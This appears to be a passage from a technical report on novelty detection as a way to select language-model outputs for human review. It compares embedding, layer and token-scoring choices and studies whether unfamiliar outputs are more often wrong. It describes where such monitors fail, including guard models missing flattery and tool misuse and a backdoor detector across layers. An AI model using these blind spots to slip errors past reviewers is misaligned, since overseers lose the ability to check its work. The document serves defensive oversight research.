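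Joint scoring could flag a proof about $\sqrt{5}$ sent in reply to a question about $\sqrt{8}$. It would probably miss the false step, because that step does not make the proof a worse match for its question.

### Topic and style

A general sentence embedder is the easiest representation to obtain, because it needs no access to the policy's internals. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested 33 combinations of embedding model and pooling method, each with ten anomaly detectors. When the reference set was one category of Wikipedia entry and the anomalies came from four others, the best combination averaged an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the category. In two other tests, the reference set was positive film reviews and the anomalies were negative ones. With full reviews, every combination averaged between 0.44 and 0.56, close to guessing. With single sentences from reviews, the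 best combination averaged 0.72. Positive and negative reviews share most of their subject matter and vocabulary, as do correct and incorrect proofs, which can differ by a single numeral.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish semantic shifts from background shifts in text. Semantic features help predict a classifier's label, as the word "awful" does for sentiment, while background features, such as genre or length, do not. Roughly, a semantic shift is a change of topic and a background shift is a change of style or setting. The split depends on the task, however. Going from film reviews to restaurant reviews changes the topic, but it is a background shift if the label is sentiment.

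They compared two scores. One was perplexity under a small GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned on the reference texts. The other was low confidence in a classifier that they had trained on the same texts. Some of the AUROCs were:

| Reference texts | Foreign texts | Perplexity | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News in five categories | News in other categories | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia entries in four categories | Entries in other categories | 0.75 | 0.89 |
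| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Long film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Long film reviews | Film reviews with small edits that reverse the sentiment | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Sentence pairs for a logic task | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Perplexity was better at detecting changes of style, and the classifier was better at detecting changes of topic. Neither did well on small edits that change the meaning, which are the cases most like the false proof. Perplexity's AUROC of 0.05 means it almost always scored the antonym pairs as more familiar than the reference pairs. The two sentences in each antonym pair are nearly identical, and language models assign high probability to repetition. A proof that repeats a common pattern gets high probability for the same reason.

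The text sometimes contained enough information to identify the foreign examples. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, using examples of the foreign texts, and it separated the antonym pairs from the reference pairs with an AUROC of 0.97. On the edited reviews, it reached only 0.78.

### What fine-tuning keeps and discards

A novelty score can use the internal vectors of a model trained for a particular task instead of those of a general embedder. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) computed Mahalanobis distances from the embeddings of the language model RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning it to classify the reference texts. Fine-tuning raised the average AUROC for detecting changes of topic from 0.74 to 0.89, but lowered it for changes of style from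 0.93 to 0.72.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning discards features the task does not need. In one test, the reference reviews averaged 19 tokens and the foreign ones 230, so length alone nearly separates them, but it helps little in predicting sentiment. Chen and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could use a sentence's embedding to recover its length and to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Accuracy on both tasks fell as fine-tuning went on, and so did detection of the foreign reviews.

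Training methods that try to preserve the original features helped only partly. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar texts, the original embeddings accepted 30 per cent of the texts with a foreign style and the fine-tuned ones accepted 81 per cent. The best preservation method reduced that to 60 per cent. A simpler remedy is to compute the distance in both the original and the fine-tuned embeddings, standardise each distance using its mean and standard deviation on familiar texts, and average the two. Averaged over both kinds of change, this score, called GNOME, accepted about 8 percentage points fewer foreign texts than the best earlier method.

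A reward model is fine-tuned too, so its embeddings probably reflect what the human judges cared about and omit much else. Feng and colleagues observed something similar in a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe. Its embeddings of familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Some kinds of misbehaviour unlike anything in the training data, including extreme flattery, lay along the same line.

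If the judges often rejected proofs because of false steps, the reward model may have learned to represent such steps. It would then probably give the false proof a lower reward, and a novelty score would add little. If the judges mostly rewarded clear layout, the false proof would be close to the good ones in the reward model's representation. The policy's hidden states might contain more information about whether a step is valid, but that information would affect a distance score only if it moved the proof away from the reference proofs. Even within one reward model, hacked outputs can stand out in one representation and not in another.

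### Early, middle and late layers

A language model computes a new vector for every token at every layer, so "the model's embedding" could mean any of dozens of vectors. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that lower layers mostly capture words and surface features, middle layers capture grammar, and upper layers capture meaning. The false proof's words and grammar are ordinary. The numeral 8 might be unusual in a lower layer, but a correct proof about $\sqrt{8}$ also contains it. If any layer represents the error as an error, it is probably one of the upper layers.

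The last layer is not always the best choice. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three models on a standard collection of embedding tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often about halfway through. The paper suggests that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but have not yet lost useful information through compression. But these tasks do not measure novelty detection. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) also notes that complex abstractions need deeper layers than simple tasks do, and the validity of a proof is presumably a complex abstraction.

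Direct evidence on detection doesn't settle which layers to use either. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, averaging Mahalanobis distances from several depths gives a better signal than using the last layer alone. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) found that the best depth varied substantially between domains. A team could use known foreign examples to weight the layers, but the weights may then suit only that kind of example.

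The best layer also depends on the model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The signal appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2, so the proposed detector monitors all of them. A team that picks a layer for one policy should therefore retest that choice when it replaces the policy.

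A sparse autoencoder offers another way to represent a layer. One of the scores in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) counts the features that are active on a new input but were never active on trusted data. This score could pick out the false proof only if the autoencoder had a feature for invalid inference, or something close to it, that no reference proof had activated.

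### Pattern collapse and the path through the layers

Mathematical answers pose a special difficulty for output embeddings because answers to very different problems end up close together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this pattern collapse in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*. One cause is that different problems can have the same answer, as $1+3$ and $\int_1^3 x\,dx$ both equal 4. The other is that answers use very few distinct tokens, mainly digits and a few symbols. In one set of easy arithmetic problems, 16,136 output tokens included only 14 different ones, while a sample of 10,000 tokens from translations included 2,980.

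Embedding the question does not solve the problem. In a small demonstration, the embedding of "2+3+4=?" had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with that of an algebra problem about powers of $x$ and $y$, but only 0.65 with that of "8-0+9=?".

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to measure how the embedding moves from layer to layer instead of where it ends up. At each layer $l$ they average the output's token vectors into $y_l$ and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance $f(y_l)$ from the reference outputs at that layer. The novelty score is the average change between neighbouring layers:

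$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left| f(y_l) - f(y_{l-1}) \right|$$

For example, suppose one output has distances of 10, 12, 11 and 11 at four successive layers, and another has distances of 10, 25, 8 and 11. Both end at 11, so a last-layer score cannot separate them. The average size of the change from one layer to the next is 1 for the first output and 11.7 for the second.

They give a mathematical argument that when endpoints are forced together, the paths are more likely to differ. The argument assumes that the embeddings at different layers are independent, which is unrealistic because each layer computes its output from the one before. The measurements are more convincing. In a 32-layer Llama 2 model trained on simple arithmetic word problems, the embeddings for familiar and unfamiliar problems behaved similarly up to about layer 20. After a few more layers, the embeddings for familiar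 problems settled, while those for unfamiliar problems kept changing.

The table gives average AUROCs for two models. The distant problems came from fields such as geometry and precalculus, and the similar ones were other sets of word problems.

| Score | Llama 2 7B, distant | Llama 2 7B, similar | GPT-2 XL, distant | GPT-2 XL, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output embedding | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
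| Input embedding | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Perplexity | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Trajectory | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The improvement is large, especially where the output embedding did worse than guessing. But the reference set was small, with 360 problems for training and 240 for testing, all of one simple kind. The method also beat the alternatives on multiple-choice questions, where every answer is one of four letters, so it may suit queues of short, fixed-format outputs.

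Longer outputs, such as proofs rather than numerical answers, do not reliably prevent the collapse. Wang and colleagues embedded full worked solutions with a general sentence embedder and tried to tell five fields of mathematics apart. The AUROC ranged from 0.40, with counting and probability as the reference set and number theory as the foreign one, to 0.92, with geometry as the reference set and counting and probability as the foreign one.

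There is also little reason to expect the trajectory score to catch the false step, because its correlation with whether the model's answer was correct was only about 0.15. That figure combines familiar and unfamiliar problems, so it may partly reflect the greater difficulty of the unfamiliar ones.

### Averaging over tokens or scoring each one

Most of these methods average the vectors of all the tokens, which dilutes a local error. If a proof has 200 tokens and the false step moves one token's vector by a distance $d$, the average moves by only $d/200$, and the squared distance falls from $d^2$ to $d^2/40{,}000$. In a real model, each token's vector depends on the text before it, so later tokens change as well, but the dilution can still be severe. Feng and colleagues saw this with perplexity in conversations where the assistant misused its tools. In one, a user asks for a pizza and the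 assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Few of the tokens are surprising individually, so the average surprise stays low.

Another option is to use only the last token's vector. In most current language models, a token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last can reflect the whole output. Feng and colleagues compared three ways of combining token vectors, using Mahalanobis distance alongside a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B. Without any distance score, the guard model detected 38.8 per cent of misbehaving conversations, averaged over the seven test sets, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on familiar safe conversations.

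| Source of the vectors | Average over tokens | Largest value of each entry | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.3 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
| Guard model | 39.3 | 40.6 | 44.8 |

Only using the vector of the guard model's last token made much difference. The guard model produces its verdict from that vector, so training concentrates useful information there. A standard reward model also computes its score from a single embedding, which may work as well. But even with the guard model's vector, the detection rate for conversations like the one about the pizza was only 2.7 per cent.

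Whether the last token or the mean over tokens works better depends on the data. With one version of Llama 3, Xiao and Fan obtained an average AUROC of 0.90 for spam text messages using the last token and 0.79 using the mean. For one category of Wikipedia entry, the same model scored 0.75 with the last token and 0.95 with the mean. Practice also varies, and *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a detector for unfamiliar attacks on language models, averages the tokens of the second-to-last layer.

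Scoring each token separately and keeping the highest score prevents ordinary tokens from diluting the score of an unusual one. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this for models that control robots and found that computing distances separately for each token position helped. Positions in a robot's planned sequence of actions correspond from one run to the next, but token positions in proofs don't, so a text version would have to compare tokens in similar contexts. It would also have to correct for length, since a long output is more likely to contain an odd token by chance. If token scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 200 would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, even in a flawless proof.

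Token scores have the best chance of locating the false step, but a score based on the reference proofs could easily flag a correct proof instead. In every reference proof, the number after "so $a$ is divisible by" repeats the number just before it. The 8 in the false proof follows that pattern, and the 4 in a correct proof would break it.

### When the reference set is human-written

Using good human answers as the reference set can go wrong, even when a team has plenty of them and few reviewed outputs. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) suggests why. It reports average cosine distances, which run from 0 for vectors pointing the same way to 2 for opposite ones, in a dataset covering 27 language models and ten domains. The average distance was 0.30 between machine texts, 0.47 between human texts, and 1.60 between a human text and a machine text. The encoder may account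 for part of that gap, because its contrastive training pulls some groups of texts together and pushes others apart.

Suppose human answers have mean 0 and variance 1 along some direction, and the policy's outputs have mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. Nearly all the outputs then have squared distances from the human mean between 23 and 27, while human answers average 1, so every output looks extremely novel. The ranking depends on small differences in how machine-like the outputs are, and the correct and false proofs get almost the same score.

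Machine text may not look novel when human text is varied enough to surround it. In a second dataset, which included paraphrased, misspelt and otherwise altered machine text, Zeng and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.87 between human texts and 0.79 between human and machine texts. If the policy's outputs in the example had a mean of 0.5 instead of 5, their squared distances would be about 0.25, and almost none of them would look novel. The house numbers likewise sat inside the distribution of photographs.

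A reference set of reviewed outputs from the same policy avoids both problems. If experts have reviewed too few outputs, they could check a sample of the policy's answers to prompts that people have already answered. Subtracting the distance to a background set helps only if the shared machine style affects both distances equally. In Ren and colleagues' summarisation experiment, only the reference summaries were human-written, so any trait common to all the model's summaries would raise every output's relative score. If it raised them all by the same amount, the ranking would not change, but a score of zero would no longer reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar outputs.

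## How well detectors recognise unfamiliar language-model outputs

Ren and colleagues established the method for testing the first premise, that detectors can recognise unfamiliar outputs. They took models with known training data, gave them texts from other sources, and checked whether novelty scores could distinguish the resulting outputs from the models' usual ones.

### Summaries and translations

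The summariser was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on BBC articles and their summaries, which are typically one sentence long. It then summarised other publishers' news articles and informal text such as Reddit stories and chat dialogues. The AUROCs in the table measure how well each score separated summaries of these texts from summaries of new BBC articles.

| Score computed on the summary | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
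|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.709 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Logistic classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The distance scores did well even on near-OOD news articles, where perplexity did badly. Averaging perplexity over ten runs of the summariser, with random parts switched off each time, took ten times the computation and raised the figure for CNN and the Daily Mail only to 0.497. The logistic classifier was best on news, but its scores for near-OOD and far-OOD summaries largely overlapped. Relative distance placed the other publishers between the BBC and the informal text, which makes it more useful to a team that wants a ranking.

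Relative distance also performed worse when Ren and colleagues computed it on the article instead of the summary, reaching only 0.828 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. They suggest that bad summaries, such as those with repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from the human-written ones in the reference set. If so, the summary's score partly reflects bad writing as well as an unfamiliar source.

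The second model translated English into French. Relative distance on the translations reached AUROCs of 0.939 for the Koran, 0.951 for texts about information technology and 0.959 for film subtitles. Every output score failed on legal text, with AUROCs from 0.355 to 0.507. The legal texts shared a lot of vocabulary with the training data. A sample of that data contained 48.8 per cent of their distinct words, compared with 45.4 per cent for new text from the same source as the training data. The model also translated legal text better than anything else, averaging 0.781 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.674 for that new text. A reviewer looking for bad translations would therefore have lost little by skipping the legal text.

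### A replication with different numbers

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated much of this work. The results for Reddit stories and dialogues were close to the original ones, but plain Mahalanobis distance on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles reached 0.627, far below the original 0.944. One possible reason for the gap is that their procedure builds the reference set from the model's own summaries, whereas Ren and colleagues used human-written ones.

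The two studies' results differ even more for perplexity in translation. On film subtitles, its AUROC was 0.359 in the original study and 0.913 in the new one. Each group trained its own translation model, so they computed perplexity from different probabilities. An AUROC from one model is therefore weak evidence about how the same score will perform on another.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute some of the failures to averaging over tokens. In their toy example, every familiar output has one token vector near (1,1) and another near (−1,−1), while every foreign output has one near (−1,1) and another near (1,−1). Both kinds average to about (0,0), so the distance between averages can't separate them. Their method, AP-OOD, learns a set of directions from the reference outputs and, for each direction, computes a weighted average that favours tokens pointing that way. It then compares each weighted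 average with the same average over the whole reference set and adds up the squared differences.

On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, this raised the AUROC from 0.627 to 0.935. When the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of BBC summaries as familiar, plain Mahalanobis distance also accepted 89 per cent of the foreign summaries, while AP-OOD accepted 30 per cent. The improvement in translation was much smaller. AP-OOD's AUROC on the outputs averaged 0.774 over eight foreign datasets, compared with 0.744 for nearest-neighbour distance. Legal text remained difficult, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.65 for all the embedding and perplexity scores.

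### Separating groups without ranking their members

The original study's most important result for a review queue is that summary quality varied by dataset. Ren and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale of 1 to 5, with three ratings per summary. The average ratings were about 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for dialogues.

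They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of summary pairs that the two rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. In the table, a positive figure means more novel or more perplexing summaries tended to be rated worse.

| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All together |
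|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

Over all four datasets, relative distance predicted quality better than perplexity did. Among summaries of BBC articles, it hardly predicted quality at all.

Both results can be true because most of the pairs in the last column compare summaries from different datasets. Four sets of 100 summaries make 79,800 pairs, and 60,000 of them are from different sets. A score that only separated dialogues from other texts would order many of these pairs correctly, since summaries of dialogues were usually worse than summaries of BBC articles. As an extreme case, suppose every output in one group of 100 is worse than every output in another group of 100. A score that separates the two groups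 perfectly but is random within each has a correlation of 0.50 overall and about 0 inside each group.

The same thing can happen in a review queue. Suppose 40 per cent of the assistant's database queries are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of its refund letters, and the novelty score ranks all the queries first. Reviewers who read from the top find many errors. The following week the assistant writes only refund letters, and reviewers who read the most novel ones find no more errors than they would in a random sample.

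The figure of 0.053 is uncertain, because with 100 summaries a score unrelated to quality would usually give a correlation between about −0.13 and 0.13. A weak relationship among BBC summaries is therefore still possible. The higher figures for Reddit stories and dialogues suggest that distance can rank outputs within a group when the whole group is unfamiliar. That pattern did not hold in translation, where the correlation between quality and relative distance computed on the input was 0.147 on familiar text, −0.071 on the Koran and −0.060 on information technology. Perplexity correlated more strongly with quality, at 0.309 on familiar text and 0.286 on all datasets combined.

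Ren and colleagues also discarded outputs in order of their scores and measured the quality of those that remained. Combining perplexity with relative distance left the highest-quality outputs at almost every stage. For summaries, the combination removed the Reddit stories and dialogues first and kept the BBC articles longest. Much of its success therefore came from removing whole datasets. For translation, relative distance alone beat perplexity only after the researchers had discarded more than 65 per cent of the outputs.

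### Whether distance answers the right question

Li and colleagues object that a feature-based detector measures whether an item's features are far from the training features, not whether the item comes from another source. The two differ whenever an item from another source has familiar features. In a small demonstration, they trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks to 95 per cent accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

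Li and colleagues tested how much of a detector's error comes from missing information. They took the features of four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used them to train a simple linear classifier to separate familiar from foreign images. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from labelled examples of both kinds, while a real detector has no such examples of the foreign images it will meet. The oracle still made errors on new images from the harder foreign datasets, and the researchers treat those errors as unavoidable for any feature-based method.

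That conclusion is too strong, because the oracle could only draw a straight boundary, which cannot separate two groups that differ only in spread. The oracle's errors are good evidence that information is missing, but they do not set a strict limit.

The earlier gain of more than 10 points in AUROC from keeping only the most useful directions does not depend on that limit. The researchers found the directions along which the familiar and foreign features, taken together, varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number worked best. For the two transformer models, this closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The features already contained most of the information needed to tell familiar inputs from foreign ones, but irrelevant directions had obscured it.

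However, the best directions differed between kinds of foreign image. The 32 directions that best detected new object categories made the detector worse at recognising textures and wildlife photographs. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount irrelevant directions, gave the transformers little or no improvement. Detection improved slowly as models and their training data grew. Even with the largest model tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was more than 5 per cent on the hardest dataset.

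All of these feature experiments used images. The paper's one language test used BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with confidence scores instead of distances. At thresholds where 95 per cent of familiar sentence pairs passed, so did at least 95 per cent of unfamiliar pairs based on image captions and 83 to 88 per cent of those based on Wikipedia questions. This supports the claim that confidence is a poor measure of novelty in text, but it is not direct evidence about Mahalanobis distance.

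The argument about missing features applies only partly to text. Unlike a classifier, a language model is trained to predict every next word, which encourages it to represent topic, style and format. The argument is therefore stronger for reward models and other models fine-tuned for narrow tasks, which is consistent with the earlier finding that fine-tuning RoBERTa made it worse at detecting changes of style.

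The argument about irrelevant directions applies to any embedding. Xiao and Fan provide indirect evidence of a similar problem in text. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.78 when averaged over all their embeddings and twelve datasets, and 0.91 with the best embedding for each dataset. A team could pick the best embedding only if it already had examples of the foreign text.

Li and colleagues also argue that "unfamiliar" is undefined until someone decides which differences matter. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, but 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A density model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign a typical dog one hundredth the likelihood of a typical cat. These scores are useless for finding animals that are neither cats nor dogs. A review team must likewise decide whether a familiar answer in a new language, or a familiar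 topic with a new argument, counts as novel.

One response is to use several scores at once. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Are All Outliers Alike?*, built a toy dataset with three kinds of outlier. Four detectors that each accepted 95 per cent of the familiar points caught between 15 and 81 per cent of the outliers, and each missed at least one kind. A combination of scores caught more than 99 per cent. On real images, the combination usually beat the single scores.

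### What the text benchmarks add

Recent benchmarks cover more kinds of text, but they score human-written texts rather than model outputs. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) paired eight embedding models with eight detectors. It kept one class of each dataset as normal and reduced the other to about 3 per cent of the total. The detectors had no clean reference set, so they had to find the unusual texts in the mixture. The table gives the best AUROC from any pairing, which is optimistic because a team would not know in advance which pairing to use.

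| Texts to find | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spam emails | 0.96 |
| False news about COVID | 0.95 |
| Spam text messages | 0.88 |
| False political claims | 0.79 |
| Hate speech | 0.64 |
| Offensive posts | 0.56 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the good results on spam to surface patterns such as links, repetition and nonsense words. A small embedding model did about as well as much larger ones on spam emails. Hateful and offensive posts were scattered among ordinary ones, and telling them apart often requires understanding context or recognising sarcasm.

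A change of topic is not always easy to detect either. Xiao and Fan used abstracts of psychology papers as the reference set and abstracts from other sciences as the foreign texts. The best embedding averaged an AUROC of 0.67 over their ten detectors, far below the results for Wikipedia entries. They found that neural-network detectors did no better than simple methods such as nearest neighbours when the embeddings came from a large language model. No embedding or detector was best on every dataset.

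They compared these distances with prompting a language model to give each text an anomaly score. Each prompt contained 100 normal texts and ten new ones to score. Mistral 7B reached 0.73 at finding negative film reviews among positive ones when given full reviews, and 0.82 when given single sentences. Detectors using Mistral embeddings reached at most 0.55 and 0.56. Over all twelve datasets, though, prompting averaged 0.56 and the better embedding detector 0.81. Mistral 7B is small and old by current standards, so newer models may well do better when prompted.

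### Length and format

High scores on these tests could come from differences that have little to do with content. Foreign datasets often differ from the reference set in length and layout as well as topic, and the main comparisons use them largely unmodified. The earlier comparison of short and long film reviews shows how much difference length can make.

Averaging over tokens makes shorter outputs look more novel and longer ones more familiar, even when nothing else changes. Suppose every reference output has 100 tokens, and the token vectors are independent draws from one distribution. The average of 25 such vectors has four times the variance of the average of 100, so a new output with 25 tokens from the same distribution will have, on average, four times the squared Mahalanobis distance of a reference output. An output with 400 tokens will have a quarter of it. Tokens in real text depend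 on one another, so the effect will not follow this formula exactly, but a team can check for it by plotting novelty against length.

Two studies that used the same collection of hateful posts give the clearest sign that source and format matter. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used about 40,000 safe examples from three collections of instructions for AI assistants as its familiar texts. Its detector caught 95 per cent of the hateful posts while wrongly flagging only 3.5 per cent of the safe prompts. When Cao and colleagues looked for hateful posts among ordinary posts from the same collection, their best AUROC was 0.64.

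The comparison is not exact because the detectors differed and Ganguly and colleagues had a clean reference set. But social-media posts look very different from instructions to an assistant, whether or not they are hateful, so a detector could get most of the first result just by recognising social-media posts. To show that it recognises harm, it would also have to accept harmless social-media posts.

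Vocabulary may explain some of the summarisation results too. Ren and colleagues measured how many words and short phrases each dataset shared with the BBC training articles. The overlap was 7.3 per cent for new BBC articles, 5.3 to 6.2 per cent for other news, and 1.2 to 2.8 per cent for informal text. Groups with less overlap had higher novelty scores. The summariser was trained to write in one style, so its outputs probably varied less in format than the articles did. Even so, a failed summary such as "All images are copyrighted" is both short and wrong, and a high score does not show which property caused it.

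Detectors can recognise a change of subject even when the format stays roughly the same, so format cannot explain all of their success. The Wikipedia entries in Xiao and Fan's benchmark are all encyclopedia text, and the best embeddings still separated the categories well. A useful check for any new detector is to rank the outputs by token count alone. If that gives an AUROC of 0.95, a novelty score's AUROC of 0.96 is little evidence that the detector recognises anything beyond length.

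### Models trained on most of the web

The summariser and translator were small models in which an encoder reads the input and a separate decoder writes the output. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning one network handles the prompt and response as a single sequence. The distance formulas work on their internal vectors without modification. Hofmann and colleagues also tested AP-OOD on Pythia-160M, a very small decoder-only model, and report that it was effective. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study of LLaMA models of several sizes in which fine-tuning on the familiar data could improve detection. The earlier results for mathematical answers from Llama 2, also decoder-only, varied widely from one score to another.

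It is hard to determine what a language model has not seen. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on very broad web data has made familiar and unfamiliar text harder to tell apart. Hofmann and colleagues add that the training data are often secret and that models learn in several phases, each with different data. A database query may be common in the first phase and absent from the last, so whether it counts as novel depends on which phase it is compared with.

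A team can avoid this problem by using its own reviewed outputs as the reference set. To test a detector, the team could remove every Welsh refund letter from that set, score new Welsh refund letters alongside other new outputs, and check whether the Welsh ones get the highest novelty scores. It should repeat the test with other kinds of output, including some that differ from the rest in content but not in length, language or layout. A detector that passes these tests may still miss kinds of output that nobody thought to remove.

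## Whether unfamiliar outputs are more often wrong

A detector that recognises unfamiliar outputs helps find errors only if those outputs are wrong more often than familiar ones. In the summarisation results, summaries of unfamiliar kinds of text were worse on average, but among summaries of familiar BBC articles, novelty had almost no correlation with quality.

### Foreign data and wrong answers

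Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish data from a different source than the training data from data the model gets wrong. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it handles correctly:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An input $x$ is in the model's scope if the model's answer, $f(x)$, matches the right answer, $\Omega(x)$, and out of scope otherwise. A better model has a larger scope, but a question that no customer has asked before is new regardless of which model answers it.

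The two distinctions give four combinations, which the customer-service assistant can illustrate:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A refund letter with the correct amount | A refund letter in the usual wording with the wrong amount |
| Unfamiliar | A first database query that removes the duplicate records | A first database query that removes the originals as well |

A perfect novelty detector would flag both outputs in the bottom row. A reviewer looking for errors wants both outputs in the right-hand column.

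Guérin and colleagues calculated how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They could do this without building one because they knew which test images were foreign. For each of three image collections, they used two classifiers and nine sets of foreign images. Three sets showed new kinds of object, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar images, and three contained images with small changes designed to fool the classifier.

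A classifier is always wrong about new kinds of object, because the right label is not among its options. But in most of these tests the perfect detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the errors, since the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar images. With the altered images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also flagged many images that the classifiers got right. One classifier's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on the original photographs to 80, 55 and 38 per cent as the researchers raised the brightness in three steps. Accuracy therefore fell with distance from the training data, but the classifier was still right about four in five images after the first step.

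The share of errors that a perfect detector misses also depends on how many foreign items there are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of familiar images and on every foreign one. With 10,000 images of each kind, the detector misses 500 of 10,500 errors, or about 5 per cent. With 10,000 familiar images and only 1,000 foreign ones, it misses 500 of 1,500, or a third. A review queue in which most outputs are familiar is closer to the second case. A language model is not limited to a fixed list of labels, so it can be right about something entirely new. Novelty is therefore weaker evidence of error for a language model than in the tests with new objects.

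Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors in all 54 combinations of classifier and foreign images. The detectors ranked differently at catching the classifiers' errors than at catching foreign images. Outside-the-Box, which flags an image if its features fall outside the smallest boxes that contain the training features, clearly caught the largest share of errors but not of foreign images. A team that chose its detector from published OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for finding errors.

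Outside-the-Box also worked slightly better when the researchers left misclassified training images out of the reference set. One of the classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and those images tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. Without misclassified images, the method caught 77 per cent of errors on average instead of 75 per cent, with almost no loss of precision, and the gain was consistent across the tests.

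### Using two scores

If foreign data and errors on familiar data are separate problems, each can have its own score. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a classifier's answer only if a novelty score marks the image as familiar and a confidence score marks the answer as reliable. Each score has its own threshold, and they rate the system by its best F1 score over all pairs of thresholds. They count an acceptance as a success only if the image is familiar and the answer is right.

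Measuring how well a classifier both detects foreign images and recognises its own mistakes on familiar ones can reverse a comparison based on only one of these abilities. For example, a training method called CutMix made a classifier better at the first but worse at the second, and the joint measure favoured the classifier with ordinary training.

Two scores can never do worse than one on this measure, because a low enough threshold switches either score off, so only the size of the improvement matters. Adding a specialised novelty score to confidence helped noticeably with far-OOD images but only marginally with near-OOD ones. This suggests that novelty adds most to a review queue when the assistant starts doing something very different, and little when its outputs drift slightly. The measure also counts every accepted foreign image as a failure, which makes sense for a classifier that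 has no label for the image but would penalise a language model for a correct answer of a new kind.

### Errors on rare facts

The best evidence that unfamiliar material causes language models to make mistakes comes from studies of facts that are rare in their training data. An early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these were documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large model at the time, rose from 25 per cent on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55 per cent on those with about 10,000.

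People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which is the opposite of what we would expect if questions about obscure facts were simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the link between the number of relevant documents and accuracy is probably causal.

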